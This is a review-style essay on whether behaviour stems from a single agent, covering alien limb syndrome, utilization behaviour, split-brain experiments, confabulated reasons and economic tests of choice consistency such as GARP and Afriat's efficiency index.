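Moghib and colleagues write that most of the patients in these 72 entries were men, but their own figures are 35 men and 37 women. Five patients also seem to appear twice, which would leave 67. One of the five, a 77-year-old woman whose left hand escaped her control for half an hour, is listed once as a posterior case and once as a frontal one. Moghib and colleagues conclude that the syndrome comes from disrupted communication between the hemispheres, but only about a third of their entries are callosal cases.

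Case reports also favour striking behaviour. *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome* (Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues, 2020) gives a better picture of what patients ordinarily experience. It describes a survey of 30 patients from one clinic with the syndrome that corticobasal degeneration typically causes. Twenty-five reported at least one of 13 listed experiences. Fourteen said that an arm floated up by itself, and 15 said that the limb sometimes did not feel like theirs. Only five said that the affected hand tried to stop the good one, and five felt that someone else was controlling the affected limb.

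Most of these patients also had apraxia, difficulty carrying out learned movements such as miming the use of a tool. Patients with worse apraxia did not report more alien-limb symptoms, so the unwanted movements do not seem to be just poorly performed voluntary ones. The disorder seems to affect which movements occur, not only how well patients perform them.

### Why the hand moves

In 1985 Goldberg proposed that two systems at the front of the brain prepare movements. A lateral system, centred on the premotor cortex, responds to what is in view. A medial system, centred on the supplementary motor area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, starts actions from a person's own motives. *Alien limb syndrome* (Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe, 2020) illustrates this with an apple on a table. The sight of the apple makes the lateral system prepare a reach. Normally, whether the person reaches depends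 on whether they are hungry and whether the apple is someone else's. If damage to the medial system stops it from restraining the lateral one, the hand takes the apple regardless of hunger or ownership.

Schaefer and colleagues scanned WH's brain during both unwanted and willed movements of the same hand. When an experimenter nudged his left hand lightly away from his body, it pushed back every time, although he did not intend it to. His right hand did not react to nudges. In a second scan, he moved each hand on instruction. Both kinds of left-hand movement activated the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the body, and the precuneus, a region at the back of the brain. Activity in the supplementary motor area reached the statistical threshold when he moved the hand deliberately but not when it pushed back, which fits Goldberg's theory. This support is weak, though, because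 the researchers compared nudging the left hand with nudging the right, but compared willed movement with rest.

Only the unwanted movements activated the right inferior frontal gyrus, the region that was more active in people who had mastered the go/no-go task when they had to hold back. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that WH was trying to stop his hand. If so, the activity was a response to the unwanted movement, not its cause.

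Imaging results from other patients are inconsistent. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* describes a patient with a parietal stroke whose fingers writhed involuntarily, with activity in the primary motor cortex alone. Goldberg's division between the systems is less clear-cut than it looks, since the supplementary motor area is also essential for some sequences of actions triggered by events in the environment.

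A second explanation concerns affordances, the actions that objects invite, such as grasping a handle. On this view, seeing an object automatically activates several possible actions, which compete while more information comes in. The prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, favour the action that suits the situation. After damage to the prefrontal connections, the most strongly activated action wins even if it doesn't serve the person's purpose. Wolpe and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group, in which patients with corticobasal syndrome had more severe alien limb symptoms if they had more abnormality in an area just in front of the supplementary motor area and in its connections.

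This explanation works well for a hand that seizes a doorknob. It is harder to apply to WH's hand, which pushed back when nudged, or to an arm that floats upward with nothing to reach for. Wolpe and colleagues also point out that it places the fault in the frontal lobes, so it does not easily explain cases with damage further back.

Neither theory explains why the movement feels foreign. The comparator model does. It describes how the brain might keep track of its own movements:

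1. The motor system represents a desired state, such as the hand being on the cup.
2. It computes a command that should bring the hand there.
3. It uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will feel like.
4. It compares the prediction with the sensations that arrive.

If the sensations from a movement match the brain's prediction, the person experiences the movement as their own. A large mismatch suggests that something outside the person caused it. Biran and colleagues proposed in 2006 that in an alien movement, the patient is aware that the limb is moving, but the movement starts without a desired state or a prediction, so the sensations have nothing to match.

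Schaefer and colleagues found that the precuneus, which other studies link to the experience of agency, was active in both kinds of left-hand movement but not when WH moved his healthy hand. They take this as a sign of conflict over who was acting. This inference is uncertain because the precuneus is also involved in other kinds of thinking about oneself. Healthy people sometimes take credit for actions whose results did not match the prediction, so the comparison between prediction and result cannot be the only source of the feeling of agency.

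Wolpe and colleagues try to combine all this in a Bayesian account. They start from a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensations at several levels, from "I am eating cake at my birthday party" down to the feeling of an arm raising a spoon. When a prediction does not match the senses, the brain can revise it, or the body can move until it comes true. Which one happens depends on the prediction's precision, meaning how much confidence it carries. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the brain weights signals in proportion to their precision.

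A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let 0 stand for "the hand stays where it is" and 1 for "the hand is on the apple". The person's broader beliefs about the situation favour 0 with precision 4, and a prediction in the premotor cortex favours 1 with precision 1. The combined estimate is the average weighted by precision:

(4 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.2

The hand stays close to rest. If the precision of the premotor prediction rises to 16, the estimate becomes 16/20, or 0.8, and the arm moves to match that estimate.

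Wolpe and colleagues propose that the medial regions normally set the precision of predictions in the lateral ones. Damage to the medial regions, or to their connections with the lateral ones, leaves the prediction of grasping the apple far too precise. The higher levels are intact and still predict something else, so the movement feels alien. Patients with frontotemporal dementia may also grab and use things, but they do not experience their actions as foreign. The proposal would explain this difference, since their disease damages the higher levels.

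When surgeons electrically stimulate a patient's supplementary motor area, the patient may grasp and grope involuntarily, and a weak current there sometimes produces only an urge to move. Stimulating the parietal cortex made some patients want to move, or even believe that they had, but they did not move at any intensity. Wolpe and colleagues reason that the parietal current raised the precision of a prediction, and that the undamaged medial regions lowered that precision before the prediction could cause movement.

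Wolpe and colleagues fitted this explanation to existing results, one of which fits poorly. Their patients had stronger functional connections than normal between the medial and lateral frontal regions, where one might have expected weaker ones. They suggest that this reflects inefficient communication. The explanation would be more convincing if tests confirmed its predictions, such as that longer and more complex alien movements go with damage further forward in the frontal lobes.

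The account has no separate commands or controllers with their own aims, because it treats everything the brain does as reducing prediction error. On this view, an alien hand is a fault in how one system weights its own predictions. Goldberg's theory instead involves two mechanisms, one of which can act when the other fails. Both theories fit most of the same cases, so the cases do not show whether there is one mechanism or two.

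### Using objects without being asked

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever he presented to them. He touched their palms with an everyday object or held it within reach, and gave no instructions. A patient given a carafe of water and a glass would pour some water and drink it. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour and attributed it to damage to the frontal lobes, which he thought normally keep the parietal lobes from responding to everything within reach.

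In 1986 Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru reported on 75 patients with various conditions. Among patients with frontal damage, those who showed the behaviour mostly had damage in the lower half of the frontal lobes, but the behaviour also appeared in two patients with damage deep in the brain and in ten with Alzheimer's disease. Lhermitte also described a broader environmental dependency syndrome, in which a whole situation sets off a pattern of behaviour. When he told two patients that his home was a museum, they began to inspect the furniture and comment on the pictures.

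Patients with an alien hand say that they did not mean to do what the hand did. Patients with utilization behaviour, whose actions are set off by nearby objects, see no discrepancy between their actions and their intentions and are not surprised by what they do (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014, *Utilization Behavior*). A person may therefore sincerely claim to have intended an action that an object set off, so their own report cannot settle whether a goal produced it.

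Lhermitte's method is flawed because handing someone a glass looks like a request to use it. In *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989), Shallice, Burgess and colleagues therefore left objects lying about while a patient with damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes worked on other tasks. He still picked them up and used them, mostly in the short gaps between tasks, and more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands. They called this the incidental form of utilization behaviour, and called the behaviour "induced" when it appears only with Lhermitte's method. They attributed the behaviour to damage to the supervisory attentional system, which in Norman and Shallice's theory biases or overrides routine actions when a situation is new or difficult.

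Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, compared the two methods in 25 patients with frontal damage, 10 with damage further back and 35 healthy people. They added a third method, in which the person describes an everyday activity while objects suddenly come into view, some related to the activity. The third method brought out utilization behaviour efficiently, and whether the behaviour appeared depended on the content of the task. In a 2011 study of 60 patients, which Iaccarino and colleagues summarise, Besnard's group found no incidental cases. Three of the 30 frontal patients used objects when the examiner presented them in Lhermitte's way, and 12 did so while describing an activity. The same patients could therefore show the behaviour on one test and not on another.

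If the behaviour comes from a weak supervisory system, patients who show it should do badly on tests of planning and self-control. In the 2011 study, the frontal patients who depended on their surroundings did no worse on these tests than the others, though the groups differed in how long they took on one test. Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues likewise found, in *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, that scores on such tests did not predict utilization behaviour among 32 patients. Only five of the 32 showed it, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

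Besnard's group suggested instead that patients misread the examiner's intentions and think they are supposed to do something with the object. Flanagan and colleagues tested this with stories about social blunders, asking patients to work out what the characters intended and felt. Poor scores predicted whether patients copied the examiner's gestures, but not whether they used objects. Still, four of the five object users stopped when the clinician told them to, as one would expect if they had misunderstood a request. In such cases the patient has an ordinary goal, to do what the examiner wants, but is mistaken about how to achieve it. The unified account can explain that as easily as it explains the man who flips the switch for a dead bulb. Shallice's patient is harder to explain this way, because he had other instructions and nobody had drawn his attention to the objects.

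Healthy people also respond to the examiner's implied request. Chapados Noreau (2014), in *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval*, tested 20 patients with damage confined to the frontal cortex and the fibres just beneath it, 16 with damage to the temporal lobe, and 20 healthy people. At set times during a longer examination, she silently put objects in front of them for 30 seconds. One person in each group showed utilization behaviour. The frontal patient poured some water and drank it, while the healthy participant took a tissue, wiped a laptop screen and threw the tissue away.

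Many more people merely handled the objects: 65% of the frontal patients, 50% of the temporal patients and 40% of the healthy group. These differences were not statistically significant. Most people who handled an object only once picked up the pen or paper, which is reasonable during a psychological examination.

This result counts against Lhermitte's view that frontal damage alone is enough to cause utilization behaviour. De Renzi and colleagues had already found the behaviour in only two of 52 frontal patients. Chapados Noreau argues that Lhermitte's patients had much more extensive damage, often reaching structures below the cortex. Her study is limited because she knew which group each person belonged to. She also tested the patients an average of seven or eight years after their injury, so she would have missed utilization behaviour that fades within weeks.

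### From damaged brains to healthy ones

WH's case supports the conclusion that an organised movement that appears to have a purpose can occur without the person's intention. The same hand moved both when he wanted it to and when he did not, so neither paralysis nor a general loss of control can explain the difference. The callosal patient's left hand did something more elaborate, because taking back the money depended on what the right hand had just done.

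It is a much larger step to conclude that a healthy brain contains rival agents that brain damage merely exposes. Most alien movements show little sign of being adjusted to reach a result. Wolpe and colleagues describe them as usually short, simple and isolated. Gripping a ball without being able to release it resembles the pigeon's short pecks, because both are responses to a cue that occur whether or not they achieve anything.

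Conflict between the hands is the best candidate for a second agent. *Alien Hand* (Mark, 2025), a review of the field, says that damage to the corpus callosum may leave two units that each perceive, plan and direct movement. But on that account the injury creates the division by cutting the connection between the hemispheres, as surgeons do to treat epilepsy, so the hemispheres may have worked as one system before it. Some of the conflict could also come from a simpler rule, in which a movement of one hand now triggers an opposing movement of the other. To distinguish a second agent from such a rule, researchers could block the left hand's usual way of undoing an action and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

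The damage is hard to interpret because it varies. No single site is necessary for an alien limb, and most people with damage in the relevant places never develop one. Mark cites a study that found alien hand in 3% of patients with strokes in the corpus callosum. The symptoms do not reliably match the site of damage either. Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, studied BG, a 71-year-old woman with a stroke at the back of the right hemisphere. Her left arm floated upward, as in the posterior form, but the hand also grasped objects and interfered with her right hand, as in the frontal and callosal forms, although her frontal cortex was undamaged.

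Scans of the fibres beneath the cortex suggested why. The stroke had cut long connections between the parietal and frontal lobes, and part of the corpus callosum. Mapping only the damaged cortex would have given the wrong picture of which regions had stopped working normally. Pacella and colleagues therefore doubt that the frontal and posterior forms are separate conditions. They studied only one patient, had no comparable scans of healthy people, and did not investigate signs of shrinkage in BG's brain, so their explanation needs testing in a larger group.

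The delay between injury and symptoms also makes comparison with healthy brains harder. According to Mark, an alien hand tends to appear days or weeks after a sudden injury and usually goes away within a year. In one child it appeared seven years after a stroke. The brain reorganises during such a delay, so a patient's behaviour reflects these changes as well as the loss of the damaged tissue.

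## Split-brain patients and the explanations people give for their actions

Strokes and degenerative diseases that damage the corpus callosum usually damage other tissue too. Surgeons can cut it much more precisely, and they sometimes do so to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres in people with severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. The operation spares the deep brain structures that also connect the hemispheres.

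Doctors who tested split-brain patients in the 1940s found no consistent symptoms. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found striking symptoms by controlling which hemisphere received information. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and a picture appears to one side for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. A picture to the left of the dot reaches only the right hemisphere, and a picture to the right reaches only the left. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere controls speech in most people.

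A split-brain patient can therefore name a picture on the right. If the picture is on the left, he often says he saw nothing, but his left hand can pick out the matching object. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a similar result for touch, in which patients with their eyes closed cannot name a comb in their left hand but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

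### The shovel and the chicken shed

*The Hemispheres Work Together With Some Specialization*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes the most famous case. Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

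His left hemisphere controlled the answer but had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere. In a caption that the Planetary Society reproduces, he describes it as "always trying to explain our actions".

A more recent patient, TJ, could not arrange coloured blocks into a square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

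The patient with the shovel made a choice with his left hand that fitted the task, since a shovel goes with snow, but he gave a false explanation for it. This is a single demonstration, and the examiner's question invited some answer. It shows that a person can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often people do.

### Whether each hemisphere has its own goals

Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, concluded that the operation produces "two conscious minds or selves". Some of his evidence came from monkeys with filters over their eyes, so that one hemisphere could see a press as choosing circles while the other saw the same press as choosing crosses. Both choices earned food, and the two hemispheres learned opposite rules.

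To study people, his colleague Eran Zaidel used a contact lens that covered half of the visual field wherever the eye turned. The lens let L.B., a 21-year-old patient, view photographs with only his right hemisphere for as long as he needed. He gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a thumbs-down to Hitler and a war scene, though what he said showed that he did not know which pictures he was judging. These judgements agreed with the ones he gave in words when his left hemisphere received the pictures, so if L.B. had two minds, they had much the same likes and dislikes.

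The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half has its own way of assigning values and setting goals. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) tested P.S., a boy whose right hemisphere had unusually good language, against this standard. He rated 16 words from good to bad, and each word was flashed to one hemisphere at a time. The right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. In a second test about a month later, the hemispheres' ratings matched exactly on 12 of 16 words.

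LeDoux and colleagues also asked P.S. questions aloud but flashed the key word only to his right hemisphere, and he answered by arranging Scrabble letters. When asked which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although in speech he usually said he would be a draftsman.

This is the most direct evidence that a split-brain patient's hemispheres have different goals, but it is weak. A boy with an intact brain might name racing one day and drafting the next. The ratings also changed between the two sessions, which suggests that mood affected them. To show two sets of goals, the researchers would have needed to repeat the questions and find that each hemisphere gave consistent answers that differed from the other's.

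### One mind or two

In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues challenged the view that split-brain patients have two minds. They ran many tests on two patients. Neither could compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But both could report where a stimulus was, and often what it was, anywhere in the visual field, and they did so equally well with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

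Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offered three other explanations. Deep connections may carry rough information about location. Each hemisphere may be able to steer the hand on its own side in simple pointing tasks. And one hemisphere may pass information to the other through small movements of the eyes or face (cross-cueing).

A 1971 experiment shows how something like this might work. L.B. could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". He answered correctly, but he used a search that a person with an intact callosum would not need.

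Another patient, J.W., saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. He drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. His left hand could draw what both hemispheres had received, but he did not combine the two words into one idea. Volz and colleagues also cite a test in which dividing the display between the hemispheres let patients search for a target about twice as fast but did not help healthy people.

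In Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), *Visual integration across fixation*, patient DDC judged whether two shapes were the same and then rated his confidence. When the shapes were on opposite sides, he performed at chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials. When they were on the same side, he performed better than chance but was highly confident on only 21%. He also said the opposite-side trials were easier. His confidence was therefore a poor guide to his accuracy, which weakens the earlier study's use of confidence as a sign of conscious perception.

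In a second experiment, DDC first saw a square or a circle, and then either an X or a question mark. He had to answer "X" if he saw the X and name the earlier shape if he saw the question mark. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two items were on opposite sides and 74.2% when they were on the same side. Pinto and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought can combine information that automatic vision cannot.

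The relevant trials are those with a question mark, where DDC scored 68.7% across sides. Someone who recognised the question mark but guessed the shape would score 50%, so the evidence that the shape itself crossed over is modest. Pinto and colleagues doubt that cross-cueing could carry more than about one bit of information, but one bit is enough to distinguish a square from a circle. They reply that DDC would have noticed using such a deliberate strategy, and that patients have not mentioned one.

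In their joint review *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who come from both camps, agree that perception is largely divided after the operation and that control of responses seems unified under some conditions. They find the evidence insufficient to decide whether a patient is one conscious agent or two. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining something, so that a scanner could read an answer from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently, their answers would match about a quarter of the time. Frequent matches would be harder to interpret, since two agents who had shared a body for decades might have the same favourites.

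The disagreement has continued with new patients. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Michael Miller reported that German patients who did a computerised version of Pinto's task showed no unified control. Edward de Haan defended the earlier results from Italian patients. Both could be right about their own patients. The two patients in the 2017 study had their operations decades before the tests, as Discover points out, which gave their brains much longer to develop other routes between the hemispheres.

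### How much connection unity needs

BT, one of the German patients, still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of his corpus callosum. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped when an artery became congested. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared him with three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole structure. Each patient was blindfolded and had to point to the place where the examiner had touched a finger, or to the matching place on the other hand. They also had to name objects by touch.

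| Patient | Callosum left | Months since surgery | Touch located on same hand | Touch located on other hand | Objects named from left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 70 to 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | None | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | None | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | None | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The touch results are clear, especially for TJ. The naming results are less clear, because Bekir and colleagues count NR's three named objects as a failure and BT's four as a success. The rear fibres are usually thought to carry mainly visual information, so the team had expected BT to fail at touch.

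The group also scanned the patients' brains at rest. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, they compared four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts to 100 healthy adults. Coordination between the hemispheres fell sharply in the patients with complete cuts but looked nearly normal in the two with partial cuts, including BT.

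Unity therefore does not decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut. Above some threshold, a small connection seems to be enough to preserve it, at least for the abilities these tests measure. Sperry noted in 1977 that animals with a one-centimetre strand left at the back of the callosum could still combine what the two hemispheres perceived. But even a small fraction of the callosum is a large connection, since the tenth or so that BT kept would contain about 20 million of its roughly 200 million fibres.

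Recovery time may matter as much as the number of remaining fibres. Some earlier patients with similar remnants had lost some abilities when researchers tested them within months of surgery, whereas BT had six years to recover before his tests. Since nobody tested him soon after his operation, the researchers cannot tell whether his brain reorganised to restore the abilities or never lost them.

Synchrony between the hemispheres also does not prove that they exchange information. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, while they watched films. The patients' hemispheres became more synchronised than at rest, which the researchers attribute to both receiving the same sights and sounds. The hemispheres might likewise share goals because they share a life,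 without any direct connection. L.B.'s hemispheres had lost their main connection but still made the same judgements.

### Reasons that healthy people make up

The patient with the shovel lacked information that his speech depended on. People with an intact corpus callosum also sometimes give reasons that cannot be right. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost all said it had not.

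In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named an example from a category. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several word pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about why anyone would do such a thing, much as an observer would.

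Neither experiment shows that the reasons were entirely false. Half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, so for some of them their mother's choice of detergent may have been the real reason. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably compared the stockings in order and favoured the last pair they examined. If so, position affected which pair seemed best, and "it seemed better made" was a fair report of how they decided.

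Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues avoided this problem by changing the choice itself. In a 2005 experiment, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the switch at once on only about 13% of these trials. Counting those who later said they had suspected something, they detected no more than about 26%. Many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings, so these could not have been reasons for the original choice. The researchers called this choice blindness.

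In 2012 the group tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They secretly reversed some of the statements that 160 people had rated on a questionnaire, and 69% of those people accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Politeness towards the experimenter may have contributed, but it does not easily explain why people argued for the reversed position.

### When people report their reasons correctly

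Nisbett and Wilson thought people identify the reasons for their judgements correctly when the real cause is also the obvious one. In one of their studies, students judged a job applicant after reading a file that varied in several details. The students were mostly wrong about which details had influenced them, but they were right about what had affected their judgement of her intelligence.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what they are asked and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report the steps they are attending to, but people who explain a choice afterwards may have to reconstruct how they made it. No one can report an influence they never attended to. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested a related idea in 2013 by repeating the photograph experiment. When a trained interviewer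 first helped people recall in detail how they had made the choice, they noticed the switch in 80% of cases. The participants had evidently kept much more information about their choices than they normally used.

People can give a fluent and sincere explanation of a choice they did not make, so self-reports are weak evidence that a single purpose guides someone's behaviour. The behaviour may still have a purpose. A participant who defends a photograph she did not choose may have followed the experimenter's instruction and originally picked the face she found more attractive.

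Changing the conditions, as in the tests that separate goals from habits, is a better way to find out why a patient acted than asking him. If the scene on the left had changed from snow to a beach and the patient's left hand had then pointed to a sun hat, that would show that its choices depended on what the right hemisphere had received, whatever explanation he gave.

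## Whether a person's choices fit one set of preferences

Economists who study preferences mostly look at what people choose as prices and budgets change, rather than the reasons they give. They ask whether a single utility function could account for all of a person's choices. If it could, the unified account would correctly describe the person's behaviour, though the brain might still produce that behaviour in several ways.

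### Two weeks of fruit

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 50 cents and pears cost $1, and she buys 4 apples and 8 pears. In the second week the prices switch, and she buys 10 apples and no pears.

In the first week, 10 apples would have cost only $5. She could have had them and $5 worth of other fruit, so she must like the mixed basket better. In the second week, the mixed basket would have cost $8. She could have had it and $2 worth of other fruit, so she must like the 10 apples better. No utility function that counts more fruit as better can fit both choices.

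The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to chains of choices. When a person buys one basket of goods, she reveals that she prefers it to any other she could have afforded. If a chain of these preferences leads from basket X to basket Y, she must never buy Y when X costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when a single continuous utility function that always rises with quantity fits them all. A person can therefore pass the test with any such tastes, as long as they stay the same from one choice to the next.

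Few people pass perfectly, so economists also measure how badly someone fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget and have the contradictions disappear. In the second week, the shopper had $10 and passed over the mixed basket, which cost $8. If we cut her budget to $8, she would have no money left after buying the mixed basket, so choosing the apples would no longer contradict her earlier choice. Her CCEI is 0.8, and a person who satisfies GARP scores 1.

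Many economists would say that this shopper wasted 20% of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, from which the fruit example is adapted, objects that calling money wasted implies she could have reached the same level of well-being for less, but no utility function fits her choices. If the standard is just getting the same two baskets, she could have saved 35% by buying each in the other week, for $13 in total. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful reading, which Echenique accepts. On this reading, a score of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks each basket she bought above every basket more than 20% cheaper.

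### Scores and wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large test, with 1,182 adults from a Dutch internet panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each participant made 25 decisions, each time dividing a budget between two accounts by choosing a position on a line on the screen. The slope of the line set how much of one account a person gave up to get more of the other. At the end, the computer picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random, and paid the participant €0.25 for each point in that account.

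The average score was 0.881. The median was 0.930, according to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the four researchers, but a tenth of participants scored below 0.676. People with higher incomes and more education scored somewhat higher, as did younger people.

Choi and colleagues then compared 517 households using the score of whoever managed the finances. Among households with similar income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, and other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. Controlling for past income barely changed the result. They conclude that the score reflects an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. The study is correlational, and general carefulness could plausibly raise both the score and wealth.

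A person can get a perfect score and still make bad decisions. Someone who always puts everything into the left-hand account satisfies GARP, even when the other account offers more points at the same odds. To catch such cases, the researchers added a mirror image of each decision with the accounts swapped, which should make no difference to a person who cares only about money. With these added, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

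Researchers have given similar tests to children and, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), to a language model. In Harbaugh, Krause and Berry's *GARP for Kids*, participants chose a bundle of potato chips and fruit juice from each of 11 lists. Of the seven-year-olds, 26% had no violations, compared with 62% of eleven-year-olds, 65% of undergraduates and 2% of simulated random choosers.

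If the score measures an ability, a person who is tested twice should get about the same score. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) checked this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and the researchers wanted at least 0.75. When 97 people shared hypothetical money with a friend and repeated the task five months later, the reliability of the CCEI was 0.51. It was 0.50 when the researchers split Choi and colleagues' data in half.

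Letting people revise some of their choices did not make their consistency scores more reliable, which suggests that careless mistakes are not the main problem. Nitsch and colleagues think the scores are unreliable mainly because most people are quite consistent, so they differ too little from one another. Guessing the average score for everyone predicted people's second scores about twice as well as their own first scores did. The scores are therefore a poor way to rank individuals, but the results give the unified account some support, because one utility function closely describes most people's choices in these tasks. The unreliability also doesn't explain away the link with wealth, because random error in a score usually hides a real link and seldom creates one.

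### The same people in the supermarket

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether consistency carries over from one part of life to another. In the purchase records of a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China, they found 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these, 1,055 came to a nearby store and made 22 decisions like those in the Dutch study. The researchers scored each shopper's consistency on these decisions, then calculated a second score from the purchase records, treating each month's purchases as a choice between meat and vegetables at that month's average prices.

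The two averages were nearly identical, at 0.941 for the investment task and 0.946 for the shopping. But the shopping score is weaker evidence of consistency, because simulated shoppers who divided their spending at random averaged 0.847, compared with 0.635 for random choosers in the investment task. Under a stricter test, which requires a person's choices to be more consistent than random reshufflings of them, 77% of participants were approximate utility maximisers in the investment task and 23% were in the supermarket.

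A person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The correlation was −0.011, and three other measures of consistency gave correlations between −0.007 and 0.050.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the gap came from the kind of goods or from the setting. Another 302 customers did three tasks on a screen: the investment task, a social task in which they divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, and a food task in which they divided a sum between ham and tomatoes. The researchers also compared supermarket scores across types of food and across years.

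| Scores compared | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Investment task and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Investment task and social task | 302 | 0.41 |
| Investment task and food task | 302 | 0.31 |
| Social task and food task | 302 | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different types of food | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different years | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

Consistency is therefore moderately correlated between on-screen tasks, even when one is about money and another about food. In supermarket purchases, it is barely correlated from one pair of years to another. Stricter assumptions about preferences raised the supermarket correlations, but the correlation between consistency in the supermarket and in the investment task stayed near zero.

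Noise in the scores would weaken any correlation between them. If one trait lay behind both scores, we would expect to see a correlation of roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 for the investment task and 0.15 for the supermarket, that is √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.27. A sample of 1,055 would almost never show −0.01 if the expected correlation were 0.27, so noise could explain a low correlation here but probably not the lack of any correlation.

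The factors that went with high scores also differed between tasks. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, while people who did better on a short intelligence test made fewer plainly inferior choices in the investment task. Some of the agreement between on-screen tasks may come from screen habits. Among people who tended to pick near-middle options in the investment task, 45% also did so in the social task, compared with 20% of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is several skills, much as psychologists distinguish several kinds of intelligence.

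This is evidence against a general ability that keeps all of a person's choices consistent, but it does not show that people have different preferences in different settings. The scores measure only how consistent the choices are within each setting. A person could score 1 in both settings while taking large risks with investments and avoiding risk with food, or score badly in both while pursuing the same goals and making many mistakes.

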